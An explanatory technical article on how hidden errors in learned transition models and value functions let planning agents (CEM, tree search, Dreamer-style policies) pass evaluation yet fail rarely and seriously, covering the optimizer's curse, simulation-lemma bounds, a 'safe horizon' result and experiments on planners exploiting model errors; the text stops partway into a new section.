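# Hidden model errors in planning agents: how they pass evaluation and cause rare serious failures

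## How planning agents work and how they are usually tested

A planning agent is a computer program that predicts the result of each possible course of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. Go and chess programs work this way, and so do some robots. Engineers once wrote the prediction code by hand, from the rules of a game or the laws of mechanics. In many newer systems, a neural network learns to predict from data, and any errors in what it learns affect the agent's choices. Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time if the circumstances that reveal it rarely occur in testing. When they occur in use, the agent may do something harmful that no one could have predicted from its test results.

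### The parts of a planning agent

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time. For a robot that delivers parcels across a town, the *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including its position, its battery charge, the traffic and whether the cobbles are wet. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a robot often cannot observe the state directly and has to infer it from its sensors. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as turning left or waiting. The *reward* is a number that the designers attach to each step, say +10 for a delivered parcel, −0.1 for every minute on the road and −1,000 for hitting someone. A *policy* is any rule that maps states to actions.

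Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent adds them up with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The sum G is the *return*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds for a delivery robot that acts ten times a second. That robot would give almost no weight to what happens at the busy junction at the end of the street.

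The agent makes predictions with two learned parts. The *transition model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. For example, it might predict that if the robot turns into Mill Lane now, it will be at the bridge in four minutes with 61% of its charge. The *value function* estimates the expected return from a state, or from taking a given action in that state, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the whole trip. Strictly, a value function is specific to one policy, because the return from the bridge depends on how the robot drives afterwards.

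### Sampling plans with the cross-entropy method

A planner searches over actions and picks the best-scoring ones. A common choice for robots is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over sequences of actions and draws a batch of sequences from it. The transition model predicts where each sequence would lead, and the planner scores the outcomes. The planner then keeps the few best sequences, fits a new distribution to them, and draws again. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps the best 10, and runs 15 rounds, so it uses 4,500 predictions to make one decision.

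The agent usually carries out only the beginning of the winning plan. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) takes the first action, observes the new state and plans again from there, which is called replanning. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) plans 5 to 25 steps ahead, depending on the task, and carries out the first few actions before replanning.

Meta's RoboJEPA (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) is a current example. Its developers trained transition models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. An operator supplies one photograph of the finished task, and CEM searches for the actions whose predicted end state is closest to the photograph. A robot arm can grasp, lift and place objects this way. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model takes a few seconds.

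A wrong prediction affects such a decision when the planner scores the sequences. If the model mistakenly predicts a good outcome for one odd sequence out of 300, that sequence ranks among the best ten, and the planner draws more sequences like it in the next round. Errors also build up along a plan, because the model uses its prediction for step one as the input for step two.

Replanning corrects for some model errors. If the delivery robot drifts to the left, the next plan starts from its actual position. Replanning helps much less when the same error recurs in every new plan. A model that rates an icy ramp as safe will do so again at each replanning, until the robot is on the ramp.

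A planner can make bad choices even with a perfect model because of how it uses the model. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a toy problem in which going down earns 20 for certain, while going up leads by coin toss to one of two places, each of which needs a different second move to earn 30. A planner that scores fixed sequences of moves rates going up at 15, because any fixed second move is right only half the time, so it goes down. An agent that planned to check where it was before choosing its second move would go up and earn 30.

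### Tree search with a value function

In a board game the planner can branch at every move. The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows which move, so a Go program needs no learned transition model, but it cannot play every line to the end either. It builds a tree of possible continuations, and each pass through the tree has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, select moves that have high estimates so far or that the search has rarely tried.
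2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate how good that position is, with the value function.
4. Carry the estimate back up the line and update the figure for every move along the way.

After many passes the program plays the move that the search visited most.

Here the learned error enters mainly at step 3, though it can also enter through the network that suggests promising moves. If the value function rates a lost position as won, the moves leading there get a higher average value, so the search visits them more often. Deeper search often corrects this because it soon reaches positions where the loss is obvious. But if the value function makes the same mistake about the next ten positions, deeper search only adds more wrong estimates to the average. If the first estimate of a good move is too low, the search may never visit it enough to correct the estimate.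 MuZero, a related program, also learns its transition model, so errors in either that model or the value function can affect its search.

Many agents for continuous control combine a short search with a value function. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the scoring rule of one such agent, TD-MPC2. For a plan of N steps it is

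$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N Q_N,$$

where $R_t$ is the predicted reward at step t and $Q_N$ is the value function's estimate for the predicted final state. Searches of this kind often go only three steps deep, partly so that the model's errors have little time to build up. The price is a heavy reliance on Q. With γ = 0.99 and N = 3, everything that happens after the third step enters the score through that single estimate, at 97% of its full weight.

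### Training a policy on imagined experience

The third method does its planning in advance. Developers first fit a transition model to recorded experience. They then run a policy inside the model to produce imagined trips, and adjust the policy to earn more predicted reward. The finished policy picks the robot's actions directly, with no search. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning, as opposed to the decision-time planning of CEM and tree search.

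Dreamer is the best-known line of such agents. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the latest version, Dreamer 4, whose transition model learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The agent's policy first learns to imitate the players, then improves using only experience simulated by the model.

When a policy is trained on a model's predictions, a wrong prediction can affect the policy before the agent ever acts. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the delivery robot can pass through a bollard when it approaches at a certain angle. Training then rewards that shortcut, and the policy learns to take it. Correcting the model afterwards doesn't change the robot's behavior until someone retrains the policy. Roice, Panahi and colleagues (2024) note in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* that learned models often generate invalid states, especially over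 many steps, so a policy may spend part of its training on situations that cannot exist.

Other agents use neither search nor imagined trips. MR.Q, which Chang and colleagues compare with TD-MPC2, learns to predict the next state only to give its networks a better internal description of the situation. To act, its policy maps the current state directly to an action. MR.Q can still be affected by errors, because its designers train the policy to maximise a learned value function. But it has far fewer chances to hit on an error when it acts, because it proposes only one action, while the CEM planner described above compares 4,500 sequences and keeps whatever scores best.

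### The usual tests

Developers test the transition model by itself by measuring its *held-out error*. They set aside some recorded data, train the model on the rest, and measure how far its predictions for the set-aside data fall from what really happened. Zholus and colleagues give RoboJEPA a starting view from a scene it was not trained on, together with the actions that the recorded robot took, and average the error over nine predicted steps. Because held-out error is an average over recorded situations, it can hide a large error in a rare one. If the delivery robot's model is off by 1 metre everywhere except at one wet junction, where it is off by 50 metres, and that junction supplies one record in 10,000, the average is about 1.005 metres. The planner may also choose an action that no recorded robot took, and held-out error doesn't measure how well the model predicts the results of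 such actions.

Held-out error is still a useful guide to ordinary performance. Across RoboJEPA models of different sizes, lower error correlated closely with more success at planning. On a task where the arm had to reach around an obstacle, however, the correlation was weak at first, and a model with 300 million parameters outscored one with a billion. The trend returned after the developers trained each model on ten steps of its own predictions instead of two. These results concern typical success, though, and a model could fit the trend perfectly and still have a serious error in a few situations.

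The most direct test is to run the whole agent and record its *average return* or *success rate*. Both are averages over test episodes, so they depend on the starting conditions the testers chose. Zholus and colleagues ran more than 50,000 episodes on two robot platforms. On the real arm, their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. A success rate counts a block left on the table and an arm driven into the camera stand equally, as zero. Average return reflects how serious a failure is, but a rare failure changes it very little. If the delivery robot's return is normally about 10 per trip, and one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision with a return of −1,000, the average falls by about 1%, which a slightly faster route would hide.

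Some test episodes also run inside a learned model. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, developers can use DreamDojo both for planning and for evaluating policies. This reduces wear on robots, but a policy that exploits an error in the simulator will score well when tested in that same simulator.

The last method is *comparison with earlier versions or rivals*. A Go program plays its predecessors, and the results are turned into a rating. That rating averages over the positions that arise in these matches, and if the programs all learned from similar games, they may never play the line that exposes a shared mistake. In robotics, the choice of tasks can hide weaknesses in the same way. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that takes written instructions. It scored 53% on pick-and-place, about twice the figure for the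 largest RoboJEPA model, but 0% on lifting an object. They suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in its training data, and they warn that the two systems are not directly comparable. If they had tested only pick-and-place, π0.5 would have looked like the better system.

### When an error becomes a hidden danger

If their explanation is right, π0.5 had a systematic error, meaning one that goes in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur. Random errors mostly cancel over many trips, as when a noisy sensor makes the delivery robot's forecast a minute late on one trip and a minute early on the next. But a model that learned only from dry months will underestimate the braking distance on wet cobbles every time it rains, so its errors won't cancel however many trips the robot makes. The circumstance that brings out a systematic error, here the wet cobbles, is called its *trigger*.

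Systematic errors are common, and most do little harm. An error has to meet three conditions to pass testing and cause a serious failure later.

The condition that triggers the error must be rare in testing, but it can be common in use. For example, a robot that passed its trials in a dry town may later operate in a wet one.

The error must also change the chosen action, and the size of the error is a poor guide to whether it will. Say the canal path really takes 20 minutes and the high street 22. A model that underestimates both by 8 minutes still picks the canal. A model that is right about the high street and overestimates the canal path by 3 minutes picks the high street, although it is the more accurate of the two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π under the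 true transition model T, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for its expected return under the learned one. The pair of models is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

Finally, the consequence must be severe. The wrong turn into the high street delayed the robot by two minutes. If the model had instead missed flooding in an underpass on the robot's planned route, the water could have destroyed the robot.

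For an error with one trigger, the failure probability per trip is then a product:

$$p = P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{wrong action} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{serious failure} \mid \text{wrong action, trigger}).$$

If the trigger appears on one trip in 1,000, changes the route half the time, and one in 50 of those wrong routes ends in a serious failure, p is 1 in 100,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day would have one such failure every ten days on average. The true rate may be higher if the trigger's frequency was estimated from recorded trips. The planner chooses where the robot goes, so when the error makes a dangerous route score well, the robot will encounter the trigger more often than it did on the recorded trips.

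## Why search selects the model's mistakes: the mathematical results

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, even when the model is right on average. This gets worse as the planner compares more plans. Decision analysts worked out the basic effect for firms that rank projects by estimated profit, and the same calculation applies to a robot ranking routes.

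### The best of many estimates

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among n routes, each with a true worth of 0. The model's estimate for each route has an independent random error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the route with the highest estimate, and the highest of several estimates is usually above 0.

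To find out how far above, write Φ(x) for the chance that one estimate falls below x. The highest of n estimates falls below x only if all n do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest estimate, and its average is

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula of which this is the case for the largest value. The integral has no simple solution for large n, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to compute or approximate it. The average is about 1.54 for 10 routes, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. So a planner that compares 1,000 worthless routes will, on average, expect 3.24 from the winner and get 0.

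In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect and proved that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are each worth 0 and the average disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ, because a better option can win without a lucky estimate. In their 2007 correction to their simulation, the average is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart (they first published 0.22) and 0.07 when they are three apart.

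The curse does no harm by itself. All the routes in the example are worth 0, so the robot loses nothing by taking the one with the highest estimate, though it does worse than predicted. The choice is bad only when the inflated estimates belong to plans that are truly worse.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since two routes that differ by one side street share most of their errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average excess of the winner falls to √(1−ρ) · Eₙ, because the shared part of the error shifts all the estimates equally and can't affect which one wins. With ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 routes, the average excess is about 1.02 instead of 3.24.

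Eₙ also grows slowly. It is always below √(2 ln n), and going from 100 routes to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. If all model errors were like this, a bigger search would do the robot little harm.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value we would have guessed without it. If the plans' true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and a plan's estimate has error variance s², then the best guess at that plan's value is its estimate multiplied by 1/(1+s²). When s² is the same for every plan, all the estimates shrink by the same factor. The planner no longer overestimates its chosen plan on average, but it still chooses the same plan.

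Shrinking the estimates changes the choice only if someone knows which ones are unreliable. For example, suppose a familiar route has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unusual route has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4. Shrinking reduces the estimates to 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar route wins. But when the error is hidden, nobody knows that the unusual route's error variance is 4.

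### A rare trigger and a thousand plans

A learned model's errors need not follow a bell curve. The model may be nearly right about most plans but very wrong about a few, and in that case search is much more dangerous.

In an invented example, the delivery robot comes once in 100,000 episodes to a canal lock that engineers have drained for repair, and the model predicts that the robot can drive straight across. In that situation, 1 in 200 of the possible plans crosses the lock. The model rates those plans above all others because they look quick, but carrying out any of them would be a disaster.

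When the trigger is present, an agent that picks one plan at random has a 0.5% chance of picking a disastrous one. A planner that samples 1,000 plans independently avoids disaster only if none of them is disastrous, which has probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of cases, the sample includes at least one disastrous plan, and the planner picks it because the model scores it highest.

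| Plans compared | Average excess of the best estimate, with bell-curve errors | Chance of a disastrous plan on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.3% |

Across all episodes, the planner has a disaster about once in 100,700 and the random agent once in 20 million, so the planner's risk is roughly 200 times higher. The planner may perform superbly in its other episodes, and a test of a few thousand ordinary episodes would most likely miss the problem.

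The same arithmetic is why people use search. If 1 in 200 plans is excellent and the model rates those plans correctly, a planner that samples 1,000 plans finds an excellent one 99.3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model rates the disastrous plans *best*. If it overrated them only enough to put them in the top tenth, a search over 1,000 candidates would almost always find a plan with a higher rating. The planner would then hardly ever cross the lock, while the random agent would still do so 0.5% of the time. A large search therefore makes disaster less likely when the overrating is mild, but much more likely when it is extreme.

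For the table's figures to hold, the 1,000 plans must also be independent draws from everything the robot could do. A real planner draws from a narrower distribution, and if that distribution never produces a route across the lock, the chance is zero. With the cross-entropy method, the chance could be higher than the table suggests, because a plan that only clips the edge of the lock may score well enough to shift the next round of samples towards it.

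The share of 1 in 200 is invented, and a smaller share would greatly reduce the absolute risk. If only one plan in a million were disastrous, the planner would encounter a disastrous plan in 0.1% of triggered episodes. It would still be about 1,000 times as likely to encounter one as the random agent, because for very rare plans the chance grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Finally, nothing in the example can prevent the disaster once the agent has chosen its route, and the comparison agent picks routes at random, which no deployed robot does. A trained policy that proposes a single action might have learned to avoid the lock, or it might have learned to head for it while training in the same faulty model. The factor of 200 therefore measures what search adds when everything else is equal, not how much safer an agent without search would be.

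### How errors add up along a plan

The selection argument takes the errors in the estimates as given. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, relates those errors to the model's errors about single steps. It compares a policy's return in the real world with its return in the model.

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the model predict a probability for each possible next state. Write δ for the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. (Mathematicians call this the total variation distance.) If the model's rewards are exact, the original lemma is

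$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{\hat T}(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the bound because the model can go wrong at each step, and each wrong step can spoil the prediction of all the reward that follows. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The lemma's bound on the error is then 99 for δ = 0.01 and 495 for δ = 0.05. The second bound doesn't limit the error, because it is about five times the highest possible return.

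Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to a kind of double counting. The usual proof charges the model with a fresh error of δ at every step, including steps where the prediction has already gone astray. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the real world and the model still agree. It starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of it, so after t steps at least (1−δ)ᵗ is left. The rest can cost at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted costs gives

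$$|J_T(\pi)-J_{\hat T}(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For γ = 0.99 this comes to 49.7 when δ = 0.01 and 83.2 when δ = 0.05.

This bound is the smallest possible, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will stay in service forever and earn 1 at each step, but the robot actually has a 1% chance per step of ending up in the canal permanently. The predicted return is 100 and the true return is 50.3, so the model overestimates the policy's return by a factor of about two even though it is 99% right about each step.

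Lobel and Parr also show that, when planning with a model whose predicted returns can be wrong by at most B, the policy that looks best can be worse than the truly best one by up to 2B. This is because the model may undervalue the truly best policy by B and overvalue another by B.

These results are upper bounds, and two models with the same one-step error can fall below them by very different amounts. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this with a small video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, and when a bullseye is in the middle, that image doesn't show which way it is moving. The version with the lowest possible one-step error draws a slightly wrong second image, which looks like nothing the game could produce.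 This version has never trained on such images, so its third image is worse, and within a few steps the targets are no longer recognizable. Another version makes the same mistakes on real images but predicts sensibly from its own wrong ones, so a planner can still use it.

Learned transition models are not necessarily worse in this respect than the alternatives. In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) points out that popular methods without a model often have error bounds that grow with the square of the horizon when they are used to find a good policy, while the bound for model-based planning grows in proportion to the horizon, with both bounds measured relative to the highest possible return. He suspects that models have a bad reputation in practice because of how developers train them.

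### When the model reverses a ranking

A planner needs to rank its options correctly more than it needs accurate estimates, as in the example of the canal path and the high street. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation in terms of reversed rankings. The next question is whether a model can be wrong without reversing the ranking of any two policies.

If the set of policies is large, it essentially can't. A policy here is a table giving the probability of each action in each state. A set counts as large if it contains at least one policy together with all the policies that small changes to its probabilities would produce.

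Suppose that near some policy the true return rises by 3 for each unit on dial A and by 1 for each unit on dial B. The model has the correct effect for dial A but uses 1.1 for dial B. Turning A down by 0.35 and B up by 1 changes the true return by −1.05 + 1 = −0.05 and the predicted return by −1.05 + 1.1 = +0.05. The new policy is worse, but the model predicts that it is better. Some adjustment with this result exists unless the dials have exactly the same relative effects in the model as in reality.

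The proof then considers models that match reality's proportions throughout a small region. Because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the dial settings, a match throughout a small region extends to the whole set. Such a model ranks every pair of policies correctly. Any other model reverses some pair, unless it predicts the same return for every policy. This remains true among policies close to the best and among policies that are almost deterministic, so reversals can also affect a well-trained agent.

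The theorem counts even reversals too small to do noticeable damage, such as one worth 0.05. It also doesn't cover a planner that compares a finite list of candidates, such as the few hundred sequences in one round of CEM. Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that for nearly any finite list of policies, there is some imperfect reward function that reverses none of their rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same guarantee fails for transition models. But its counterexample is harmless, because it uses three policies that *every* possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no model can rank them wrongly. Whether finite lists are usually safe is an open question.

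### The safe horizon

The paper then counts only reversals above a certain size. A model is ε-exploitable if there are two policies such that the first is better by more than ε in reality, but the second is better by more than ε in the model. This requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε. By Lobel and Parr's bound, each error is at most B, so such a reversal is impossible if B is no larger than ε.

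Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the bound becomes

$$B = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is the *safe horizon*:

$$H=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\right].$$

An agent whose effective horizon is at most H can't suffer a reversal larger than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, an error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101 steps, or about ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. As a rule of thumb, H is a little more than √(ε/δ), so looking ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

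The tolerance ε has to be chosen carefully when rewards have a wide range. The delivery robot gets +10 for a parcel and −1,000 for hitting someone, so its rewards span 1,010 points. After rescaling, ε = 1 stands for 1,010 points of return, so the guarantee would permit a reversal that loses slightly more return than a collision. To rule out reversals worth more than one parcel, ε has to be about 0.0099, and with δ = 0.0001 the safe horizon drops from 101 steps to about 10. Large penalties for the rare outcomes that designers worry about most therefore shorten the horizon over which the guarantee holds.

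### Average error and worst error

In the formula, δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those no robot has tried. A model's held-out error is an average over recorded states and actions, so it should not be used as δ.

The wet junction supplies one record in 10,000. If the model puts all its probability on the wrong next states there and is perfect everywhere else, its average error on recorded data, measured as misplaced probability, is 0.0001. For ε = 1, using this average as δ would suggest a safe horizon of 101 steps, but the true δ is 1, which gives a safe horizon of 2 steps.

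Jiang states the simulation lemma in a form between these extremes, using an average error weighted by how often the policy *under evaluation* visits each state and action in reality. If the planner chooses the route through the junction, and the robot spends one step in ten there, the weighted error is 0.1, a thousand times the recorded average. Recorded error applies to a new policy only if the records cover the places the policy goes. A planner searching for high scores can easily propose policies that go to places the records don't cover.

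A second mismatch comes from how developers measure error. Many models predict a single next state, and developers record its distance from the true one. Measured as misplaced probability, a miss of a centimetre is as large an error as a miss of a mile, so a small distance gives no useful δ. Such models often work anyway, which Jiang explains by smoothness. If moving the robot by a distance d never changes its expected future return by more than L·d, for some constant L, then a small distance means a small error in value. This assumption is reasonable on an open pavement. At the edge of a canal, a centimetre can be the difference between a delivery and a wreck, so a model with a small average distance can still make a large error in value there.

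Some measures can even rank a false model above the true one. Jiang gives an example for the kind of training used in MuZero, which scores a model by how well it predicts rewards. A coin toss sends the agent to room A or room C. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right gives the reverse, so an agent that looks before choosing always gets 1. To test the true model, developers replay recorded actions through it. The model simulates a new coin toss, which leads to a different room from the recorded one half the time, so its mean squared error is 1/2. A false model that always leads to a room B, where both actions give 1/2, has an error of 1/4. The false model scores better however much data the developers collect, yet it predicts a return of 1/2 for a policy that actually gets 1.

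### Plans that no one has tried

Model errors would matter less if the agent could discover them without serious harm. When an agent that learns from its own trials overrates an action, it takes the action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that a learned model has no such trial-and-error correction where data are scarce. The planner can build a long plan from predictions alone and commit to it even though nobody has tried anything like it, so the agent finds out that a plan is disastrous only by carrying it out.

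Most agents replan as they go. At the drained lock, replanning prevents a fall only if the drop comes into view while the robot can still stop and the model predicts correctly from the new view. Even at two metres' distance, the model could still treat the empty basin as paving.

The other part of the reply is that the agent can collect fresh data. A planner goes where the model overrates the outcome, so it collects data where the model needs correcting. Talvitie analyses DAgger, a family of algorithms built on this idea. In each round, the agent plans with the current model, acts in the real environment and retrains the model on the results. In his version, half the new examples start from situations that the latest planned policy reaches. This solves much of the coverage problem, and the algorithm has a performance guarantee. Underrated plans are harder to correct this way because the planner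 avoids them and so learns nothing new about them. The algorithm therefore also starts some examples from a separate set of exploratory situations.

The guarantee holds only if developers can reset the environment to chosen starting points. They can do that in a video game and, with some effort, in a laboratory, but they can't restart a public street from the moment before a collision.

Much depends on whether the error can be detected before the damage is done. Replanning and retraining work well for a bad route or a dropped block, and one failure is enough to correct the whole fleet. Retraining also works for the drained lock, in a sense. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would meet that trigger about once in ten days, lose one robot, and avoid the lock from then on. If the same error had happened at a crowded crossing, even the first failure would have been unacceptable. An agent that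 learns from trials without a planner has this problem too, because it also has to make a first bad trial. The planner's particular weakness is that its first trial can be far from anything that has gone well before.

### How far the theorems reach

The results on reversals and the safe horizon hold when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent observes the state directly. A robot working from camera images meets neither condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves such cases to later work.

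The safe horizon is also a worst-case result. Some pair of model and reality reaches it, but most pairs need not come close. The paper checks this on small three-state examples with γ = 0.9. In one, the model misplaces up to 81% of the probability (δ = 0.81), and the largest reversal is 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In another, δ is 0.64 and the largest reversal is 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The model with the larger error was therefore less exploitable. An agent that plans beyond its safe horizon loses a guarantee, but this does not show that it is dangerous.

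The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists or limit how large a reversal can be, but none of them shows how often a planner will encounter one or how often it will matter. The drained lock's failure probability of 1 in 100,700 depends on an assumed trigger rate and an assumed share of overrated plans, both of which someone has to measure for a real agent.

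## Experiments with learned transition models

The theorems don't establish how often a planner will find a plan that its model rates far too highly, but researchers can measure this in a simulator. They train a transition model on data from the simulator, let a planner search with that model, then run the chosen plan in the simulator to see whether it ends where the model predicted. A failed plan does no harm there, so they can repeat the test thousands of times.

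### Prediction accuracy and reward

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether planning with models that predict better also earns more reward. They collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They planned with each model using the cross-entropy method (CEM) and averaged the reward over ten trials.

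They measured accuracy by log-likelihood, which is high when a model gives high probability to the state that actually followed. They computed it on three datasets and correlated it with reward. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy predicts reward perfectly.

| Data used to measure accuracy | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The planning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
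| Samples from all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The highest of the six correlations is 0.59, and two are close to zero. It isn't clear which data a developer should use, since the expert runs were the best guide for the cart and the worst for the cheetah.

The researchers also damaged a model on purpose to show that a harmful error need not lower the accuracy figure, since weak correlations alone could mean that reward is noisy. They took a cart-and-pole model with a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. They used an automatic search to find changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood on the agent's own runs improved slightly. A developer choosing between the two models by accuracy would therefore have picked the worse one. Ordinary training may rarely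 produce such a model, though, because it took a deliberate search to find this one.

Developers train the model to predict accurately and then use it to get high reward, a problem Lambert and colleagues called *objective mismatch*. They tried giving more weight in training to data near the best route through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route in advance.

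Newer models have the same problem in another form. Many of them compress each camera image into a list of numbers (a *latent state*) and predict the next latent state instead of the next image. In *VPFlow* (2026), a model trained to predict its own latent states had a lower prediction error than one trained to predict value, but led to worse planning. On a task with a cube, the error fell almost to zero because the network had learned latent states so trivial that they were easy to predict, and the agent never reached its goal. This case is extreme because the model used none of the standard methods for preventing such a collapse. Still, it shows that a model with a low error in latent states may predict the outside world poorly.

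Other quality measures also vary in usefulness from task to task. One of them tests how well the true physical state can be recovered from the latent state. *VIScore* (2026) reports that this measure's correlation with CEM's planning results was 0.74 on Reacher, a jointed-arm task, but only 0.16 on navigation between two rooms. The combined measure that the paper proposes varied less, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.58 on those tasks.

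### A ball through the bottom of a cup

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran the same planner with a learned model and with the simulator as a perfect model, to separate the learned model's effect from other causes of low reward. They used five simulated tasks and trained on 500 recorded episodes for each, which ranged from random movement to skilled performance.

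On four of the tasks, planning with the learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. One of these tasks was to catch a ball on a string in a moving cup, and the planner repeatedly produced plans in which the ball passed through the bottom of the cup.

The model had learned that the ball bounces off the cup, and it predicted collisions correctly when the researchers gave it action sequences that a planner had not optimized. The planner then found other sequences for which the model predicted that the ball would pass straight through the cup. A held-out test replays recorded actions, so it would not have revealed the error. Lutter and colleagues found that the planner exploited model errors most often in tasks where two moving bodies touch. Accurate prediction is hard near a contact because a tiny difference in position can completely change what happens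 next.

The fifth task was to make a humanoid figure stand, and the planner found plans in which the figure floats in mid-air. This failure would not have stayed hidden for long, because the humanoid model's predictions went obviously wrong even without a planner.

The researchers also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the simulator as its model, but it often did with the learned models. For the humanoid, the learned models led it to overestimate at almost every step. On the other tasks the most common difference was zero, so the planner's predictions were usually about right but sometimes much too high.

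Held-out error did not show which models were good for planning. Training models on longer chains of their own predictions kept lowering the error, but reward was highest with chains of three to five steps. Very long chains reduced reward on the ball task and on a task where a finger spins an object. On the ball task, only a model with coarse time steps earned high reward, although its error was ten times that of models with finer steps. To plan a catch, a model doesn't need to predict exactly where the ball goes after it hits the cup, as long as the predicted ball can't pass through the cup.

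Lutter and colleagues do not recommend models with higher error. As a single model trained, its error fell and its reward rose, but error stopped being informative when they compared two fully trained models. A measure can separate poor models from good ones without being able to rank the good ones, which may be why the RoboJEPA work found a close link between held-out error and success across models of very different sizes.

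Averaging the rewards predicted by an ensemble of five models doubled the reward on the ball task, but the researchers concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

### Running the plan after every round of search

Lutter's team saw exploitation in individual plans and in the reward gaps. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a search turns a good plan into a bad one. They tested DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, three publicly released models that work with latent states. As with RoboJEPA, the planner searches for actions whose predicted end state is closest to a picture of the goal. This distance is the plan's *predicted cost*, so lower is better.

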